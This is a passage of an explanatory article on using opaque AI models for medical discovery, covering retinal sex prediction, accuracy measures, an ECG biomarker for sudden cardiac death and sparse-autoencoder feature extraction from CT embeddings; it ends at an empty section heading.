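# AI Analysis of Medical Data for Scientific Discovery, and the Risks of Relying on Unexplained Outputs

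## What an unexplained output is, and the ways to check one

Medical researchers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on scans, heart tracings, genomes and health records to diagnose disease, estimate a patient's risk and, increasingly, search for signs of disease that nobody has described before. Many of these models return only an answer. A prediction or conclusion is an unexplained output if the user cannot find out how the model reached it.

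The best-known early case is *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018), which used data from 284,335 patients to estimate risk factors for heart disease from fundus photographs, colour pictures of the retina at the back of the eye. Blood pressure was a sensible target, because doctors can already see signs of severe hypertension in the retina. Sex was not a sensible target, yet the study's preprint, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), reported an AUC of 0.97 for sex in two separate groups of new patients: 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service for people with diabetes. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person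 without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one man's retina and one woman's, the model therefore ranked them correctly about 97 times in 100.

Eye doctors could not tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), most of them clinicians, wrote in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that their profession knew of no distinct retinal difference between men and women. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, found that 26 ophthalmologists sorted retinal photographs by sex no better than chance, and no better than 31 people with no expertise. Korot and colleagues say the task has no clinical use, but it is a clean example because the labels are plentiful and almost always right, and the model did not learn the distinction from doctors.

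### Training without a stated rule

This kind of model, a neural network, is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an image's pixel values into a number, such as the probability that the patient is male. The operations contain adjustable numbers called parameters, and the network that Poplin and colleagues used had 22 million of them.

Training starts with the parameters at random values, so the first outputs are worthless. Taking one photograph at a time, the software runs it through the network, compares the result with the label in the patient's record, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The researchers set some labelled photographs aside and stop training when results on those no longer improve, because beyond that point the network mostly memorises its examples. Poplin and colleagues trained ten networks this way, averaged their outputs, and scored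 the average on patients not included in the training.

No one has to state a rule at any step. The label supplies the right answer, the error determines the direction of the next adjustment, and the resulting rule is spread over millions of numbers that no one chose. Training worked even though ophthalmologists did not know what to look for, because the labels came from patient records.

*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier preprint from Delavari's group, tested whether the group's flexible procedure would find a pattern in any data. The group trained a copy of their network on the same photographs with the male and female labels randomly shuffled. On two test sets of new patients, the copy scored AUCs of 0.48 and 0.42, in line with chance, while their best network trained on the true labels scored 0.68 and 0.79. So the accuracy came from a real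 link between photographs and labels. The control cannot show what that link is, and some links depend on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label for reasons unrelated to the body part or disease under study.

### Why an output stays unexplained

Much of the writing on this subject starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, which attributes opacity to corporate or state secrecy, users' technical illiteracy, and the complexity of machine learning itself. Illiteracy is the easiest to fix, since it only takes a colleague who can read the code. Secrecy and complexity matter more in medicine, and so does a reason Burrell doesn't list, which is that researchers can fully understand a calculation without knowing what it means biologically.

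A company that sells a risk score can choose to keep the formula and the data behind it secret, but a contract or a law can require the company to disclose them.

Disclosure does little to reduce opacity that comes from complexity. A computation is opaque when it has more relevant steps than a human can follow, an idea that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces to the philosopher Paul Humphreys's writing on computer simulations. Anyone with the files of Poplin's network could print all 22 million parameters and still not know why it classified a given retina as male. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice, where there is too much to inspect, from opacity in principle, which arises because the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI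 and the relationship between doctor and patient, makes the stronger claim that the reasoning may not fit into any terms a human can understand. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even a person with full access to the learning mechanism can fail to understand how it produced the function that it did.

A different problem arises when a calculation is easy to follow but the biological meaning of its result is unknown. Delavari and colleagues measured the brightness of a ring around the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They averaged the grey level of the pixels from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times its radius. The ring was darker on average in male eyes, and the calculation doesn't show why. Some philosophers use "opacity" broadly enough to cover such cases. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes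 a usage in which the word refers to a modeller's uncertainty about why a simulation works, even if the simulation has few steps.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), following Burrell, argues for keeping these apart because each needs a different remedy. Publishing the code ends secrecy but doesn't reduce complexity. Replacing a network with a short formula removes the complexity, but explaining why the formula works requires physiology.

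### Two users and the numbers they need

A researcher and a clinician can need different things from the same output. The researcher wants to make a general claim, such as that male and female retinas differ in some respect. She can wait, collect more data and publish a correction. The clinician must decide whether to treat the patient in front of him, test further or do nothing. He may not care why the retina carries a signal, as long as the output is reliable for patients like this one.

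AUC suits the researcher's first question, whether the data contain any information about the outcome. *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (Peng, 2018), a Google post about the retinal study, explains the result for heart attacks and strokes in plain terms. Given retinal images from one patient who had such an event within five years and one who did not, the algorithm correctly identified the first patient 70% of the time. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 72% on the same cohort, but with only 150 events in the test group, the two figures are not distinguishable. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A clinician who wants to act on the output has to set a threshold above which the model raises an alarm, and evaluating performance at that threshold requires other measures.

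Sensitivity is the share of people with the event for whom the model raises an alarm. Specificity is the share of people without the event for whom it raises none. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk to 1,000 people, about 100 of them will have the event. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged, but doctors who used the doubled risks would treat many people unnecessarily.

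Positive predictive value is the measure most likely to surprise, because it depends on how common the event is. If 100 out of 10,000 people will have the event, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% will correctly flag 80 people and wrongly flag 990, giving a positive predictive value of about 7.5%.

| | Will have the event | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
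| No alarm | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 alarms, 80 are right, or about 7.5%. The alarms are still useful, because a patient with one has about 7.5 times the average risk, while a patient without one has a risk of about 0.2%. Whether an alarm justifies acting depends on the action, and a cheap blood test for 1,070 people is easier to justify than surgery. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were going to have the event, the same model would raise 800 true alarms and 900 false ones, and 47% of alarms would be right.

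This is why the figures from the retinal studies would not carry over to disease. Korot and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 88.8%, a specificity of 83.6% and a positive predictive value of 87.3% for predicting sex, but their test set had nearly equal numbers of men and women. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but the condition affected one person in a hundred, only about 5% of positive results would be correct.

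Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the patients tested, so an accuracy figure describes how a model performs on a particular group of patients. Korot's group ran an external validation, which tests a finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. On photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the camera differed and many more patients had eye disease, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Among eyes with damage at the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, it was 69.4%. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 for sex in a mixed clinical population, well below 0.97.

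### Three ways to check an output

A user deciding whether to believe an output can follow the model's reasoning, test the conclusion independently of the model, or rely on its measured track record.

People can follow a model's reasoning when the model is small. The usual heart-risk calculators combine a few known quantities such as age, blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol. A clinician can see which of them raised the score, notice that the patient quit smoking years ago, and discount the result. Nobody can do that with a model of 22 million parameters, so researchers rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. These are most often heat maps marking the parts of a picture that mattered most. Peng wrote that with such maps the Google team had "opened the 'black box'". That claim was too strong, because by the team's own account the maps came from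 separate, smaller networks trained for the purpose, not from the ones that achieved the published accuracy. For predictions of sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, where they say that such maps show which region mattered but not which feature in that region the model used.

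A heat map can still give a researcher an idea to test, and the best option is to test it independently. In a 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from retinal photographs, studied heat maps and other visualisations of it, and wrote down 14 specific guesses about how male and female retinas might differ. They then measured those features directly in 100 photographs that the network had never processed, and nine of the 14 differed between the sexes. At the usual threshold, about one test in 20 comes out positive by luck alone, so they measured the nine again in 400 further photographs, with a statistical correction for running several tests. Five still differed. Male eyes had a longer network of blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

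Anyone with retinal photographs and image-measuring software can then check the five differences without relying on the network, so it no longer matters whether the heat maps were faithful. After a short training session on these differences, the ophthalmologists who had performed at chance improved markedly.

The photographs for both rounds of measurement came from a single Vancouver hospital, so the result has yet to be confirmed at other clinics. The differences are also small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations in the preprint. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a random man would score higher than a random woman on the largest difference alone about 58% of the time. Four of the five differences concern blood vessels and probably overlap, so combining them may not add much. Most of what lifted Poplin's network to 0.97 is therefore still unexplained. Korot and colleagues suspect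 it may remain so, because people can't combine tiny differences across billions of pixels as well as a network can.

In an interview with Schley (2026), in *Q&A*, Dajiang Liu, who directs AI and biomedical informatics at Penn State College of Medicine, asks researchers to test AI predictions independently. He says the predictions can narrow a search but still need experimental and clinical validation. A clinician can sometimes test a prediction for a single patient. Poplin's team also estimated HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, from the retina. Their estimates missed by 1.39 percentage points on average, against 1.67 for guessing the group's mean every time. A doctor who doubts such an estimate can measure HbA1c directly with a blood test.

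No blood test can confirm today that a patient will have a heart attack within five years. When a model too complex to follow makes such a prediction, a clinician can judge it only by the model's track record. Clinicians can't build that record alone. If events are as rare as in the worked example, a doctor with 500 such patients would see about five over the whole period, far too few to tell a good model from a poor one. Someone else must have counted the model's hits, misses and false alarms at the threshold the clinician uses and in similar patients, and for many newer models no one has. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (Muneer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews large imaging models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It reports that accuracy often drops considerably on outside data, and that studies following patients forward to their actual outcomes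 are lacking.

A track record is less useful to the researcher. High accuracy in new patients at several hospitals supports the claim that retinal photographs contain information about sex. It cannot establish what that information is, or even that it comes from the retina rather than from how the clinics took the pictures. She has to make further measurements to establish either.

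## A heart-risk sign found through a deep learning model

Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and four co-authors studied a model that predicts sudden death from an electrocardiogram (ECG). An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Once the model predicted well, the team built a second model to show what the first was responding to, and found a feature of the heartbeat that the medical literature had not described. Their paper, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body that indicates a disease or the risk of one.

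The journal also released the referees' objections and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*. The file is about an earlier draft, and several figures changed before publication.

### Why ejection fraction misses most of these deaths

Most of the sudden deaths that an implantable defibrillator could prevent begin with ventricular tachycardia, in which the heart's main pumping chambers beat far too fast, or ventricular fibrillation, in which they only quiver. The defibrillator detects these rhythms and ends them with a shock. It is hard to choose who should get one before the first attack, which is often fatal.

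Doctors decide who gets a defibrillator mainly by using ultrasound to measure left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. The usual cut-off is 35% or less, according to the review *Sudden Cardiac Death in Patients with Heart Disease and Preserved Systolic Function*. People at or below the cut-off run the highest risk, but they are few, so most sudden cardiac deaths occur among people above it. Subgroup figures in the *Peer Review File* allow a rough estimate of how the deaths were distributed in the draft's Swedish sample.

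| Ejection fraction on record | ECGs | Sudden death within a year | ECGs followed by sudden death | Share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or less | 1,922 | 4.4% | about 84 | 18% |
| Above 35% | 17,631 | 0.8% | about 141 | 30% |
| None | 69,861 | 0.34% | about 238 | 51% |

Half of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death came from people with no ultrasound result. Measuring everyone would not solve the problem, because ejection fraction measures pumping and these deaths start with an electrical fault. An autopsy series, *Left ventricular ejection fraction and myocardial fibrosis in sudden cardiac death*, covered 716 victims who had had an ultrasound. Only 15.4% had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and nearly two thirds had one of 50% or more. *Sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction*, which pooled data on 140,204 heart attack patients, found AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.56 for ejection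 fraction within the groups it examined. Among people on the same side of the 35% line, the exact value barely helped predict who would die suddenly, and adding many other clinical variables did not improve the prediction.

The cut-off also selects many people who turn out not to need the device. In their critique *Can AI tell you who needs an ICD?*, JMM and two colleagues point out that most recipients die without their defibrillator ever firing.

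### Training, and the data the team left sealed

In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer calls his 64-layer network "kind of a workhorse model everyone uses" and says the interesting part is the data. The team had more than 440,000 ECGs from roughly 180,000 patients in Sweden, matched to death certificates. The network learned to predict whether a certificate would record a sudden cardiac death within periods of six months to two years. The team left out ECGs taken after a patient received a defibrillator, because the device could change both the tracing and the outcome. The final risk score also used predictions of the patient's ejection fraction and of death from competing causes.

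According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of patients to training and 30% to validation, and left the remaining 40% untouched in what they called a lockbox. They put all of a patient's ECGs in the same part. Otherwise, a network might have recognised a patient whose earlier ECG it had already processed. This would be a form of data leakage, in which a model receives information in training or testing that would not be available in real use.

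The sealed 40% guards against overfitting by the researchers themselves. A validation set shows when a network has only memorised its examples, but researchers also use the validation results to adjust the model, try other definitions of the outcome and keep what works. After enough rounds, their choices fit chance patterns in that particular set of patients, even if nobody cheats. The only remedy is to test the model on data that could not have influenced any of those choices.

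Obermeyer planned to retrain the model on the 60% of the data already in use, following the same procedure, freeze it, and reproduce the main results on the lockbox. He told the editor of *Nature* that he would understand if the outcome led the journal to reconsider. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results, which can be compared with those in the draft.

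| | Draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECGs tested | 89,414 (validation set) | 119,541 (sealed set) |
| AUC for sudden death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| Size of high-risk group | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden deaths per year in that group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| AUC for dangerous rhythms, United States | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC for arrhythmic arrest, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The Swedish AUC rose when the team opened the lockbox, whereas it should have dropped if the draft's accuracy had come from tuning to the validation set. The retrained model had twice as much training data, which probably explains some of the rise, so the comparison can't rule out a little overfitting in the draft. Any such overfitting would not affect the published figure.

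The team based its definition of high risk on the trials that established defibrillators, where the median rate of sudden death among patients without the device was 4.9% a year. The flagged group's rate was 7.0%, higher than both that figure and the 4.6% among patients with reduced ejection fraction, who made up 1.9% of the sample. Out of 10,000 ECGs, the model would flag 220, and about 15 of those would precede a sudden death within a year. Another way to select patients, by reduced ejection fraction, would pick out 190 ECGs, about 9 of which would precede a sudden death within a year. In the draft's sample, roughly 52 ECGs in 10,000 preceded a sudden death. If the final sample was similar, the model flagged about three in ten of those.

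News reports also emphasized that 86.1% of the patients the model flagged did not have a known low ejection fraction. Many of them had never had the ultrasound that measures it, so the older test had not failed to detect their risk. By the draft's subgroup figures, about half of the flagged ECGs came from patients with no measurement on record. A better comparison is with patients whose measured ejection fraction was normal. Among them, Patient Care Online reports, the model identified a group with a sudden death rate of 6.4%.

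The ultrasound still adds information about risk beyond the ECG. In the draft, predicted risks matched actual deaths well overall, but patients whose ejection fraction had been recorded died suddenly more often than the model predicted. Patients with both a high-risk ECG and a low ejection fraction fared worst.

### Whether the model predicts the right kind of death

Death certificates are weak labels for this purpose because, as JMM objects, "sudden cardiac death" on a certificate doesn't establish that a defibrillator could have prevented it. If a blocked coronary artery set off the fibrillation, the device may shock the heart back into rhythm and the patient may still die of the blockage. The sealed data don't solve this problem, since all three parts of the Swedish dataset take their labels from the same certificates.

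The two foreign datasets partly address this, because their outcomes came from other sources. In a large American health system, the outcome was a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. The 2.2% of ECGs that the model rated riskiest had a 29.1% rate of such episodes over the next year, compared with 3.8% overall. In Taiwan, the team used a hospital registry that documented cardiac arrests case by case, and tested whether the model could distinguish patients who later had arrhythmic arrests from controls. The model succeeded in both countries, so it probably does not rely on a shortcut peculiar to Swedish ECG machines or paperwork.

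The team also ran a placebo test, which checks a method on an outcome it should fail to predict. A model that only identified very sick people would predict deaths not caused by arrhythmia about as well as arrhythmic arrests. In the draft, the AUC for non-arrhythmic deaths was 0.585, significantly lower than for arrhythmic arrests. The confidence interval (0.545 to 0.662) excluded the chance level of 0.5, which suggests that the score also carries a little information about general ill health. Most of what it predicts still seems specific to arrhythmia.

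One referee saw a pattern in the draft suggesting that the riskiest patients might be dying of something a defibrillator can't treat. As predicted risk rose in the Swedish data, recorded dangerous rhythms made up a shrinking share of all events, and sudden deaths a growing share. The authors replied that a rhythm is recorded only if a doctor catches it on a monitor before it kills the patient, and the riskiest patients may die too quickly for that. They ran a simulation in which testing fell by about 10% in the top tenth of risk, and it reproduced the pattern, which shows their explanation could be right. They added the referee's explanation to the paper as a second possibility.

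According to the *Peer Review File*, another referee called the foreign datasets "forced" validations because their populations and outcomes were too unlike the Swedish ones, and wanted them moved to a supplement or removed. The Taiwanese patients had come to an emergency department, and their sample was small. It had 4,107 ECGs, of which only about 67 preceded an arrest, going by the file's base rate. Obermeyer's team kept the results in, arguing that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that a model is more credible if it predicts death certificates, reviewed cases and recorded heart rhythms than if it predicts only one of these. This seems a good argument that the signal is real, but it does not make the three AUCs comparable with one another.

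The same referee asked why the model predicted dangerous rhythms better in America than in Sweden, though it had not been trained on American data (the AUCs in the draft were 0.792 and 0.743). The authors agreed that a higher event rate can't by itself raise an AUC. They thought Swedes were healthier and more alike, which makes ranking them by risk harder. They also thought American hospitals record these rhythms more diligently because insurers pay more for patients who have them. They tried to check how often each country tests for these rhythms but found too few Swedish records of monitoring.

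Clinicians have more reason to worry about the threshold for flagging an ECG. In an early draft, the model flagged the 1.8% of ECGs with the highest predicted risk in each country. A referee pointed out that a new hospital would not know what predicted risk marked its own top 1.8%, so the team applied the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, everywhere. In the American data, this cut-off flagged 22.6% of ECGs, and 10.9% of those flagged preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year. A hospital that adopted the Swedish cut-off unchanged might have to follow up more than a fifth of its ECGs.

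### Altering a heartbeat until its predicted risk rises

Other groups also predict cardiac arrest with AI. UW Medicine describes University of Washington models that use ECGs and health records. Obermeyer's study is unusual because its next step was to find out what the network had learned, in a form a cardiologist could see.

Heat maps would have shown only where to look in a tracing, as they had with retinal photographs, so the team built a generative model, a network that produces realistic new heartbeats. According to the podcast Code & Cure, it was a variational autoencoder, which has two halves. One reduces a heartbeat to a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other redraws the heartbeat from that list. Training arranges the embeddings so that a small change in the numbers produces a slightly different heartbeat that still looks real.

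The researchers then joined the two models and morphed heartbeats in four steps:

1. Take a real ECG from a low-risk patient and convert it to its list of numbers.
2. Use the risk model to find a small change in the numbers that raises predicted risk.
3. Redraw the heartbeat from the changed numbers.
4. Repeat until the predicted risk is high.

In order, the frames show one heartbeat changing as the risk model's score for it rises. The generative model keeps every frame plausible. If the team had altered the voltages directly, the quickest way to raise the score might well have been to add tiny jitters that no heart produces.

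Much of what changed in these films was familiar to cardiologists, which is reassuring, since a method that missed the known signs would be hard to trust on an unknown one. The new change was in the QRS complex, the tall spike that marks the activation of the ventricles. An ECG has twelve leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. In the lead called aVL, the spike normally rises to a peak (the R wave) and then drops sharply into a dip (the S wave). In the high-risk versions, the downstroke was slurred, meaning that it fell gradually, and the sharp dip disappeared.

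The film of artificial heartbeats only suggested a pattern, so the team used two simple numbers to test it on real patients. The first difference is the change in voltage from one reading to the next, so it measures steepness. The second difference is the change in the first difference, so it measures how abruptly the trace bends. A slurred stroke has low values of both. Anyone with ECG recordings can calculate them without either network.

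That matters for replication because the authors have not released the risk model's weights, the trained parameters another group would need to run it. A referee called this disappointing. The authors replied that they would prefer to share the weights but were unsure how European privacy law applies to a model trained on patient data. They added that other groups could start by testing the two differences.

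### How much of the prediction the sign accounts for

A slurred downstroke in aVL tends to accompany a long-known sign called left axis deviation. In this condition, the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity, or its axis, tilts to the left, often because one branch of the heart's conduction system is blocked. A referee asked how much the new sign added, and the team responded with regressions that controlled for axis, heart rate and the standard ECG intervals.

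In the draft's Swedish data, a first difference in aVL that was one standard deviation lower was associated with an extra 0.10 percentage points of sudden death risk over the next year. An axis one standard deviation further left was associated with an extra 0.08 points. The average risk was 0.52%, so these are relative increases of a fifth or less. The new sign therefore adds about as much information as the axis and does not duplicate it. The link between the second difference in aVL and sudden death was indistinguishable from zero after these adjustments, although the second difference helped predict recorded dangerous rhythms.

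The authors also checked whether other known signs might be the same thing under another name. The delay from the start of the spike to its peak was not longer in high-risk tracings than in others. Fragmented spikes, which can follow a heart attack, have extra notches, so they should show higher differences, but the new sign has lower ones.

In the *Peer Review File*, the other referee found it "striking and almost startling" that so much depended on a single lead, and asked how well each of the other leads worked alone. In response, the team calculated the two differences in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on one lead.

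| Lead | AUC of first difference alone | AUC of a network trained on the lead | Sudden death rate in that network's top 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| III | 0.61 | 0.78 | 2.1% |
| V5 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| All twelve | – | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The sign was visible mainly in aVL, but nearly all the leads had predictive power. The network trained on aVL alone was among the weaker ones. After adjustment for the axis and other factors, the first difference in V5, a lead on the left side of the chest, was more strongly linked to sudden death than the one in aVL. The authors wrote that the result challenged their prior belief. They now think that aVL is where people notice the change most easily, and that the cause is some diffuse process in the heart muscle.

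Part of the spread arises because the leads overlap. The ECG machine computes aVL from the same limb electrodes that supply leads I and III, so information in one is bound to appear in others. However, the chest leads have their own electrodes, and several of them performed best.

The sign captures only a fraction of what the network uses. If doctors ranked patients by the first difference in aVL alone, the top 1.8% would have a sudden death rate of 1.4%. Ranking by the second difference would give 1.6%. Both rates are about three times the average, but they are well below the full model's 6.1% and also below the rate among patients with a low ejection fraction. A cardiologist who learned to spot the slur could not use it to identify high-risk patients as well as the model does. The authors concede that the two differences are a rough proxy for what the films showed, which was itself only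 part of the signal, and say their purpose is to generate hypotheses about physiology. Researchers try to recover more of what a model has learned with other techniques, such as sparse autoencoders, which separate its embeddings into many individual features.

The leading hypothesis is fibrosis, a fine scarring that breaks up the electrical wave as it crosses the heart muscle. Scientific American reports that magnetic resonance scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. The autopsy series gives it some indirect support, since 228 of the 449 victims with a normal ejection fraction had scars visible to the naked eye. But those scars were large rather than diffuse, and the figures have no comparison group of people who died of something else.

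### Whether these patients would benefit from a defibrillator

A high risk of sudden death is a reason to implant a defibrillator only if the device would lower it. Some of the patients with high-risk ECGs already had one, so the researchers tried to estimate the benefit from existing records. They fitted a regression of roughly this form:

risk of death = a + b × (high-risk ECG) + c × (defibrillator) + d × (high-risk ECG and defibrillator)

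The coefficient of interest is the last one, d, which measures how far mortality among high-risk patients with a defibrillator departs from what their risk group and device would each predict separately. The draft put the benefit at a 60.3% reduction in deaths from all causes. The published figure is 54.4%, and ScienceAlert's *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* describes it as a reduction in sudden cardiac deaths. The two figures may measure different outcomes, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean the effect shrank.

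A referee noticed that the plain defibrillator coefficient, c, in the draft's table was positive for sudden death, which seemed to suggest that the devices caused the deaths they are meant to prevent. The authors attributed this to selection. Doctors implant defibrillators in people they expect to die suddenly, and they are often right, for reasons that neither the ECG score nor the ejection fraction captures. Their judgement is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both who has the device and who dies.

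That reply makes the table defensible but also shows how fragile the estimate is, because doctors' choices about who gets a defibrillator can make the devices look harmful in one coefficient and helpful in another. Someone with a high-risk ECG who has a device has usually seen a cardiologist, was well enough for the operation, and probably gets better care in general. The same regression, applied to patients with a low ejection fraction, gives a benefit close to what randomised trials found in that group. This calibration exercise is the paper's best defence, and it is decent evidence that the method isn't wildly off. But the biases may not be the same among people whom the ECG flags and the ultrasound doesn't, because doctors had different reasons for giving them a device.

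JMM raises a related problem with the ECGs. Doctors had already treated many of these patients, and treatment can leave marks on a tracing, so the network may have learned to recognise patients whose doctors were already concerned, as well as signs of heart disease. Leaving out ECGs taken after an implant removes only the most obvious of these marks.

Obermeyer's case study shows that a researcher can start with an opaque prediction and find a sign that people can see, measure and try to refute. One success isn't enough to estimate how often this will work, because we don't know how many other attempts found nothing or found only an artefact.

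More retrospective data won't settle whether a patient should act on the score. The team is now working with health systems to run the model on existing ECGs, notify the people it flags and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously, according to HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026). The patches could show whether dangerous rhythms occur in these patients and what triggers them, but the team writes that a randomised trial is needed to find out whether a defibrillator prolongs life. JMM would have the trial randomly assign flagged patients to a defibrillator or ordinary care, let those in the second group have the device as soon as they meet an existing criterion, and count deaths from every cause.

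Even on the favourable estimate, the gain for each patient would be modest. If defibrillators prevented 54% of sudden deaths in a group where 7% a year die suddenly, implanting them in 100 people would prevent about four such deaths in the first year. Researchers running the trial would have to weigh those four prevented deaths against the infections, faulty leads and needless shocks among all 100.

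## Extracting candidate disease markers from models at scale

Obermeyer's team used a model trained to predict one cause of death to find one sign. Other researchers now start from a broadly trained foundation model and search its embeddings for many possible markers at once. They don't have to decide beforehand which features of a scan or a blood sample to measure.

Heat maps offer a more limited way to extract candidate markers. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Discovery and Clinical Validation*, measured the shape and texture of the regions that heat maps highlighted in tumour images. On public sets of brain and breast images, the highlighted regions mostly helped to classify the tumours. On kidney scans from University of Florida hospitals, using those regions instead of the whole tumour generally made the classifiers worse. A heat map is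 also specific to one prediction, so every new question needs a new classifier.

### Splitting an embedding into features

Merlin, a foundation model for abdominal CT scans, turns each scan into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A researcher could test each number for a link with later disease, but she would struggle to interpret a hit, because a single number typically mixes several unrelated findings. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a few active features out of a long list of possible ones. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used one that works in three steps, with a loss that measures how well they went:

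- Encoder: z = xE + a
- Selection: s = TopK(z, K)
- Decoder: x̂ = sD + b
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the embedding, a row of d numbers, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across scans. E is a table of adjustable weights with d rows and n columns, and a is a list of n offsets. Together they convert x into z, a list of scores, one for each of the n features. TopK produces s by keeping the K highest scores and setting the others to zero. D is a second table of weights, with n rows and d columns. Each row is one feature's direction in the embedding space. To rebuild the embedding as x̂, the decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, sums the results, and adds b, a list of d offsets. L is the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂, and training adjusts E, a, D and b to make L small.

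Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the autoencoder has three features, K is 1 and all the offsets are zero. The encoder scores a feature by multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the products.

| Feature | Direction | Score for patient 1, embedding (1.5, 2.1) | Score for patient 2, embedding (2.0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.50 | 2.00 |
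| B | (0, 1) | 2.10 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.58 | 1.20 |

For patient 1, feature C scores highest, so s is (0, 0, 2.58). The decoder multiplies C's direction by 2.58 and returns about (1.55, 2.06), with a loss of 0.0036. If the encoder had kept A instead, the decoder would have returned (1.5, 0), with a loss of 4.41. For patient 2, the encoder keeps A and the decoder rebuilds the embedding exactly. The first number of the embedding is high in both patients, but the autoencoder attributes it to C in patient 1 and to A in patient 2.

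Holland and colleagues set n to 8,192 and K to 40. Autoencoders of this size tend to split broad findings into many narrow ones, so the team trained theirs to rebuild the embedding four times, from the first 128 features alone, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 8,192:

L = ¼ Σ ‖x − s₁…ₘD₁…ₘ − b‖², for m = 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192

The subscripts mean that only the first m features and their directions are used. Because the early features have to work without the later ones, they tend to capture broad findings. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes a different variant, BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of samples, so complicated samples can use more features than simple ones.

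Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images and found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of the full embedding's performance on later tasks. But the training loss measures only how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the embeddings, with no reference to disease or anatomy, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a feature corresponds to something a doctor would recognise.

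### What Glyph searched

Holland's team, based mainly at Stanford, began with 20,391 abdominal CT scans from 14,652 patients at Stanford's main hospital. They added the radiologists' written reports and about 1.6 million laboratory results of 350 types. They embedded the scans with Merlin, the reports with a general-purpose text model, and the laboratory results with their own model. They then used a separate sparse autoencoder for each kind of data to extract 4,285 features: 3,315 from reports, 343 from images and 627 from laboratory results.

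The outcomes came from the diagnosis codes that hospitals record for each visit. The team grouped 16,553 distinct codes into 1,692 conditions and ranked those with enough cases by how well the embeddings predicted a first diagnosis one to four years after the scan. They took the top 150 and dropped nine that were not really diseases, such as "other abnormal blood chemistry", leaving 141. This selection makes sense for a search, but because the embeddings already did best on these conditions, the share of successful tests is a poor guide to how the method would do on diseases in general.

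For each feature-outcome pair, the team fitted a logistic regression and calculated an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis rise when the feature is one standard deviation more active. A report feature that the team labelled "cirrhotic liver morphology and varices" had an odds ratio of 2.45 for later liver cancer. If a patient's risk were otherwise 1%, a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature would put it at about 2.4%.

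### Six hundred thousand tests

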